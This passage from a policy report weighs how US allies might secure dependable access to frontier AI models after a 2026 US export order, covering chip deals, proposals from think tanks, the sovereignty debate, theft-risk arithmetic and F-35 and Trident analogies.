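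| South Korea, October 2025 | No quantity | No commitment | Joint export promotion; no guarantee of supply | General cooperation | National institutes to cooperate | No |
| UAE, May 2025 | Large supply, subject to US approval | Not mentioned in published summaries | American-run cloud services, no named model | None known | None known | Unclear from published summaries |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Supply in general terms | Not mentioned in official descriptions | "Systems" and applications, undefined | General cooperation | None known | Probably not |
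| India, February 2026 | More trade in GPUs, no quantity | None known | None known | General cooperation | None known | No |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Supply-chain cooperation | No commitment | A subject for cooperation only | General cooperation | None known | No |

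### Why chips are easier to promise than models

Qatar needs US permission to import advanced chips, so the Commerce Department can offer that permission in an agreement. It can offer much less on models. The US government doesn't own Claude or GPT-6, so it can't promise Japan a copy unless the developer agrees. A missing export licence also isn't usually what stops a Japanese ministry from getting closed weights.

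The US government could still make useful commitments about its own conduct, such as giving a partner 90 days' notice before ordering restrictions on a hosted model, or exempting the partner's hospitals and power companies from such an order. These commitments would place no burden on the developers and would directly address what happened in June. None of the partnership agreements is known to include such a clause.

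### What partners give in return

The Gulf states have mostly offered investment. Qatar's chip agreement follows a broader May 2025 deal that the U.S. Department of Commerce values at at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion in November 2025, and the Emirates promised their matching investments. These totals cover far more than AI and extend over many years, so they can't be used to calculate a price per chip.

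Japan and South Korea promised in 2025 to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States, but they did so in trade agreements that lowered American tariffs on their goods. In Britain's case, most of the investment was meant to come from the United States. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the deal, though some of the related projects, such as Stargate UK, have since stalled.

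Partners that need licences also accept security conditions. Qatar's agreement sets rules on physical and remote access to the chips and requires data centres to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance continuously, so an American agency will have some oversight even of the chips QAI owns. The Emirates agreed in 2025 to align their national security regulations with American ones.

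US partnerships sometimes require limits on Chinese suppliers. G42, the Emirati company building the campus in Abu Dhabi, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. GPPi suggests that Washington might go further and make access to restricted technology conditional on buying American products for the whole AI stack.

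The exports programme's restrictions on Chinese companies and models currently apply only to what a consortium sells. The call for proposals sets no rule about what else the buyer may use. A Kenyan ministry could buy a designated package and still run Kimi, a Chinese model, on other servers, unless its contract or a separate agreement with Washington forbade it.

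## Should the United States give its allies deeper access?

The United States should probably give its closest allies more dependable access to its best models, starting with notice before any new restriction. The case for giving them copies of the newest weights is much weaker, because Washington can't recover weights once they are stolen, while it can renegotiate a promise of notice that it regrets.

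Some analysts want American companies to keep their models on servers they run themselves. Others want better terms for close allies, and many Europeans think their countries should own whatever they can't do without.

### The case for selling access and keeping control

IFP recommends American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies, mainly because the provider can check its customers and cut off their access. It also gives commercial reasons. A cloud company can often serve a new customer from existing data centres, whereas a country that buys its own hardware may wait years. Cloud customers also keep paying for computing power and the software that runs on it, while a country that buys only chips can run Chinese software on them.

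IFP counts customers' "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" as a commercial advantage, but acknowledges that most countries want American technology without depending on America. To make the arrangement easier to accept, it suggests including tools that let a government test the models for itself.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants the United States to export as much AI as possible. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the technology with the most users and developers will win, even if a rival is better. For example, the institute considers the American mobile phone standard CDMA technically superior to Europe's GSM, but GSM had more than 90 per cent of the market by 2014 because more companies had adopted it.

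If that is right, each restriction may lead customers who can't get an American model to build on something else. The institute criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for needlessly alienating allies such as Portugal. But it doesn't propose giving Portugal the weights of a closed model, and selling hosted access widely would serve the institute's purpose.

### The case for treating close allies differently

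Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, thinks Washington was wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Head Topics, she wants Australia to get priority access to the most capable American tools and wants Western countries to share a common set of software. She argues that the United States relies on these allies and that high American standards will spread only if it works with them.

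Giving its Five Eyes allies deeper access would also protect the United States. The five countries share intelligence, so a hacker who gets into an Australian network may find American secrets there.

United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* offers a more detailed plan for Australia. The centre, at the University of Sydney, wants Australia to get the same models as American users, and a dependable American-run service inside Australia for sensitive work. It recommends negotiating with three groups:

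- the US government, for an agreement that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models
- the developers, for prompt access to new models, including on classified systems
- the cloud companies, for commitments on capacity, continuity and price in return for good investment conditions

The proposed exemption follows a precedent from AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence trade without licences. But Washington still requires licences for some listed technologies, and frontier models would be obvious candidates for a similar list.

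Australia would need to offer something in return, and the centre suggests minerals, data centres and expertise in testing models for national security risks. The United States imports its entire supply of 12 critical minerals, and China produces 98 per cent of the world's gallium, which chipmakers use. The centre thinks Australia should make itself indispensable without threatening to withhold anything, because a threat would damage the trust that makes Australia a valuable ally. That is sensible advice, but the order applied to Australians in June even though Australia already had its minerals and its alliance.

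Some Europeans want to use economic leverage to secure access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe can't build a competitor to Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, backed by credible trade threats. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain, which together might bargain for access that none could get alone. For example, the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need.

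These proposals are mostly about when allies get a model and how securely they can rely on it. Neither Trahan nor the Australian centre asks for copies of the weights, so even if their proposals were adopted in full, an Australian agency would still be using a model that an American company controls.

### The case for owning what you depend on

European advocates of digital sovereignty worry about which AI systems would still work if relations with Washington broke down. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe must develop and operate its own models because American ones can be "shut off at any time". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", referring to the aircraft maker that European countries built together to compete with Boeing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers of its own because companies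 may stop releasing open-weight models.

Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty more modestly, as the ability to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which doesn't require self-sufficiency. By that standard, Denmark could use Claude every day and still be sovereign if it kept an adequate replacement ready.

Australians are having the same argument. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues against bargaining for access in the most critical areas, because a country that has to negotiate for access is still dependent. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, in the same publication, calls for Australia to build a national model and require foreign technology companies to reserve part of their local data centres for Australian use.

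The United States Studies Centre thinks a national model would be a waste of money. The most detailed Australian proposal would spend up to A$5 billion over five years, while frontier development costs about US$500 billion by one estimate. The centre argues that a lagging model would be too weak to replace American ones if Washington restricted access, and would otherwise cost more than importing them.

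That argument is more persuasive for cybersecurity than for office work, where a lagging model is usually good enough. But a government that only wants a backup for translation can download an open-weight model for free. A national model becomes much more useful if developers stop publishing weights, as Hein fears, or if open-weight models handle the national language badly.

### Would copies abroad make theft more likely?

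Each copy gives thieves another place to try. How much this matters depends on how secure the existing copies are and how many new ones there would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing a model from its American sites and a 1 per cent chance at a well-guarded site in Canberra. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95 per cent

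One careful ally adds about one percentage point. With ten such allies, the risk rises to about 14 per cent:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99¹⁰) = 14.1 per cent

So the risk of theft is a stronger argument against giving copies to all of NATO than against giving one to Australia. The chances of theft at each site wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a flaw in a protective chip could expose every site that used it.

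There is too little evidence to replace these invented numbers with real ones. By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's weights. Developers generally don't publish how well each site would withstand a foreign intelligence service, so outsiders can't compare the security of a site in Canberra with that of one in Virginia.

Other defence secrets have leaked from both allied and American companies. In 2016, hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35 fighter, from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees. The same year, a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in California to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from American contractors. The Australian theft is more a reason to worry about small suppliers than about Australia, and a sealed deployment would involve far fewer companies than a fighter jet.

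Washington could reduce the damage from a theft by letting allies hold only older weights. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a thief with a year-old general model would gain little over what anyone can download. Holding back newer weights doesn't work as well for cybersecurity models, because it is unclear how soon open models will match Mythos.

### How likely and how costly is another cut-off?

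The June order alone isn't enough to calculate the odds of another cutoff, but Washington has cut off partners from other services. In March 2025, it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv over peace talks. The satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government imagery service. Those measures put pressure on one government, whereas the June order restricted two models and affected every foreign customer. Being a close ally gives a country some protection against being singled out, but very little against an order that applies to everyone.

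GPPi expects any US administration to use access as both a reward and a threat as long as American developers remain ahead. This would let Washington influence an ally even without issuing another order. Danish officials, for example, might soften their position in a trade dispute because they remembered what happened in June.

Companies can also make access worse without a political dispute. The United States Studies Centre warns that they may raise prices once customers are locked in, or serve larger markets first when computing power is scarce. A promise from the US government would not protect Australia against either, so the centre also wants agreements with the companies.

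It is also uncertain how much harm a cut-off would do. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* says Australian universities, government agencies, health systems and industry have built American-hosted models deeply into their operations. Fable 5 was only three days old, so its loss did not show how much harm losing a model that institutions rely on would do.

A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose a ministry with 10,000 employees loses all its hosted AI for as long as Fable 5 was off, which was 12 working days. Each person loses half an hour a day, and an hour of work costs $50:

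10,000 × 0.5 × $50 × 12 = $3 million

A ministry of this size could run its own open-weight model for about $1.45 million a year. As a backup only, the system would pay for itself if such a cut-off happened about every two years. Cut-offs seem unlikely to be that frequent, so a smaller backup would probably make more sense for ordinary office work. For a power company that relies on AI to detect intrusions, a single afternoon without it could cost more than running a backup for years.

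European companies haven't changed course much. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says most still put AI adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty. They may have judged the danger small. But a company also has no reason to consider how its own outage would harm the rest of the country, so governments may need to be more cautious than companies.

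### What governments said and what they did

Allied governments complained loudly in June. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest by an Australian security think tank, describes reliability as the main issue for allies. By early December, most of those governments had not paid for everything they had announced.

| Government | What it said | What it had done by early December 2026 |
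|---|---|---|
| European Commission | US measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" | Proposed an investment fund with a target of €50 billion |
| Seven EU countries | Europe needs its own advanced AI research | Launched a joint laboratory, due to start work in 2027 |
| Austria | The EU should explore hosting Anthropic | Sent the Commission a letter |
| Britain | Washington should exempt British users | Awarded the first contracts under a £180 million programme for domestic AI companies |
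| India | Democracies need unrestricted access to the best models | Signed a five-year agreement between its armed forces and Sarvam |

Austria's proposal that the EU host Anthropic, reported in The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026), would not have prevented the June cut-off, which didn't depend on where the servers were. Anthropic would probably have to stop being an American company to escape such orders, and the US government would be unlikely to let the company's technology leave the country without objecting.

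The figure for the European fund is the largest in the table and the least certain. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called €50 billion a "sufficient starting point", according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). But CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* reports that the fund has no fixed budget and that the Commission wants it running in 2028. Member states and the European Parliament still have to approve the proposal. The fund would also invest in quantum computing and other critical technologies, so AI would get only part of the money.

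In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists asked EU leaders to reserve money for AI in the 2028–2034 budget. They warned that whatever Europe fails to secure in the current negotiations won't exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December to combine public computing power with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The American chipmaker AMD is a founding partner.

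The seven countries are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this would keep about 11,400 chips busy:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

A training run of 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed models, would take about 70 million chip-hours if the chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum. The laboratory could complete one such run a year, but only if it did little else and could link enough chips in one place.

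But EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientific research, rather than a replacement for Claude. Its founders favour open science but haven't decided under what licences they will publish models or weights. A Polish ministry that loses access to an American chatbot in 2027 will therefore probably not find a substitute at EFAI.

Europe's larger aim is to get more computing power. According to Dada, Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with more than 75 per cent for the United States. She wants Europe to reach 20 per cent within five years. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that an industrial AI plan the Commission received on 30 November aims for 15 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, Europe would have to triple its share while American companies keep building at home.

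At the Paris summit where EFAI launched, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eight large European companies presented joint projects, including computing capacity that Mistral AI and ASML would develop. TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports that the funding isn't final and that the companies had been coordinating since February 2025. The June order therefore didn't start the projects, though it may have helped them along.

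Australia negotiated for access instead. Its signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, obtained access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would get future models, according to United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI*. Both governments could get better models this way much sooner than by building their own, though they would still depend on American consent.

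### Do restrictions push partners towards Chinese models?

They probably do to some extent, but low prices seem to matter more. American companies didn't need to fear an export ban on American models, yet they were turning to Chinese ones months before the June order. ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) cites CNBC figures from the routing service OpenRouter, where Chinese models had handled more than 30 per cent of American companies' text every week since February, compared with an average of 11 per cent over the previous year. GLM-5.2 performed almost as well as Opus 4.8 on one test of AI agents at about a fifth of the cost.

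The America First Policy Institute points to Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which made DeepSeek and Alibaba models the default on its phones in 2025. The institute says more than 40 per cent of African smartphone users now default to Chinese models. That figure may simply reflect Transsion's market share, and people don't necessarily use the assistant that comes with their phone. Transsion also chose these models before the June order, so its choice is better evidence for selling cheap American models in Africa than for giving weights to allies.

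The governments that responded most visibly to the June order mostly chose domestic suppliers or asked for better American terms. None is known to have replaced American models with Chinese ones throughout its administration. But ministries rarely publish which models they run, and an official can download Kimi without signing a contract that journalists could find. Researchers would need government usage figures by country from before and after June to measure the order's effect properly.

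Washington's restrictions may also make Chinese models less available. ASPI reports that Beijing considered limiting foreign access partly because it feared someone could use Mythos against Chinese interests. If both countries restrict their models, a Brazilian ministry that turned away from American models could eventually lose access to the newest Chinese ones too. This strengthens the European case for building models at home, though building them would still cost as much.

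### Is hosted access enough for defence and intelligence?

Secure servers inside the country are enough for some of this work. The Australian government has already accepted such an arrangement for its A$2 billion top secret cloud, which Amazon will operate and which should begin running in 2027. The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia should keep most of its AI work on American-run services and insist on local servers for sensitive tasks. But it warns that Australia has no alternative to Amazon at the top secret level.

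Local servers protect a country's documents better than they protect its ability to use the model. Australia marks its most closely held secrets AUSTEO, for "Australian Eyes Only". The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that this label doesn't settle who controls a capability built from those secrets. If an agency fine-tuned a closed American model on AUSTEO files, the files could stay secret while the agency still needed an American company's permission to run the fine-tuned model.

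Some secrets also concern the United States itself. Danish analysts studying American intentions towards Greenland could hardly do that work on a system run by an American company, however good the encryption.

Allied commanders, like the Pentagon, have reason to fear that a provider might object to an operation, and the US government might object too. Allies therefore need at least a disconnected system that they can keep using without anyone's approval when they plan military operations or choose targets. An ordinary hosted service is fine for summarising foreign newspapers.

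There is little public evidence about the work in between, such as analysing intercepted messages. Armed forces don't usually publish how their systems perform when a connection fails or a provider refuses a request. It is also unclear which models Amazon will offer on Australia's top secret cloud, or how old they will be.

### What the F-35 suggests

The F-35 is an American fighter jet that about 20 countries have bought or ordered. Its users depend on mission data files, which help its sensors recognise threats such as a particular Russian radar. *Australia's Fight for Algorithmic Sovereignty*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says the United States manages these files and Australia can't modify them independently. Australian, British and Canadian staff do help prepare their own countries' files, but they work in a laboratory on a US Air Force base in Florida.

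This closely resembles a sealed deployment. The Pentagon denied in March 2025 that the jet has a "kill switch", and an Australian F-35 could still fly if the files stopped coming. But it would gradually get worse at recognising new threats, and spare parts would run short. Allies have accepted these terms for their most important combat aircraft, so they don't automatically reject dependence on American updates.

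Israel negotiated better terms, which let it add its own electronic systems and weapons to its F-35s. An ally would want roughly the same freedom to adapt a model through fine-tuning. Few other countries could expect such terms, because Israel is a large customer with its own advanced defence industry.

Turkey was a partner in the F-35 programme and planned to buy 100 jets. Washington removed it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish companies made about 900 parts for the F-35. The Pentagon spent years replacing those parts. Turkey's removal is a reason to doubt that supplying minerals or hosting data centres would guarantee a country access to AI. The United States Studies Centre could fairly reply that Washington trusts Australia more, and that the parts were easier to replace than a scarce mineral.

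A model is much easier to copy than an F-35. A spy who steals the jet's software still needs factories and years of practice to build the aircraft, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Sending an ally one more copy of a model therefore creates a much greater risk of losing the technology than selling it another 50 jets. AI also changes faster, so an ally cut off from new models would fall behind much sooner than one cut off from new jets. An F-35 can serve for decades, whereas Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

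### What Trident suggests

Britain's nuclear deterrent comes closer to what supporters of deeper access want. Britain leases its Trident missiles from a pool in Georgia that it shares with the US Navy, but builds its own submarines and warheads. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, and Washington has no technical means of stopping one. The United States has let an ally hold one of its most dangerous technologies and decide alone when to use it.

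Britain's nuclear deterrent still depends on the United States in the long run. Its Trident missiles return to Georgia for maintenance, and in 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded that the deterrent would probably last months rather than years if the United States withdrew all support. A similar arrangement for AI would let Britain run a closed model on its own hardware for any lawful purpose, without a key that could expire during a crisis, but Britain would rely on the developer for new versions.

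Trident involves one exceptionally close ally and few enough missiles that both navies can count them and would notice if one went missing. A thief can copy model weights without removing anything, so the developer might never find out. The US government also controls the supply of Trident missiles, but it does not control the supply of Claude.

The relationship between the two governments also rested on more than trust. In 1946, Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

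Even then, American plans could change. In 1962, the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had been counting on, mainly because of its cost and failed tests. Britain bargained hard and got Polaris, Trident's predecessor, instead.

This history supports the Europeans who want to build their own models, since Britain got better terms after showing that it could manage without American help. But Britain had the means to build an atomic bomb in 1952. No ally has yet shown that it can build a model as good as Mythos, and EFAI's budget suggests that Europe won't build one soon.
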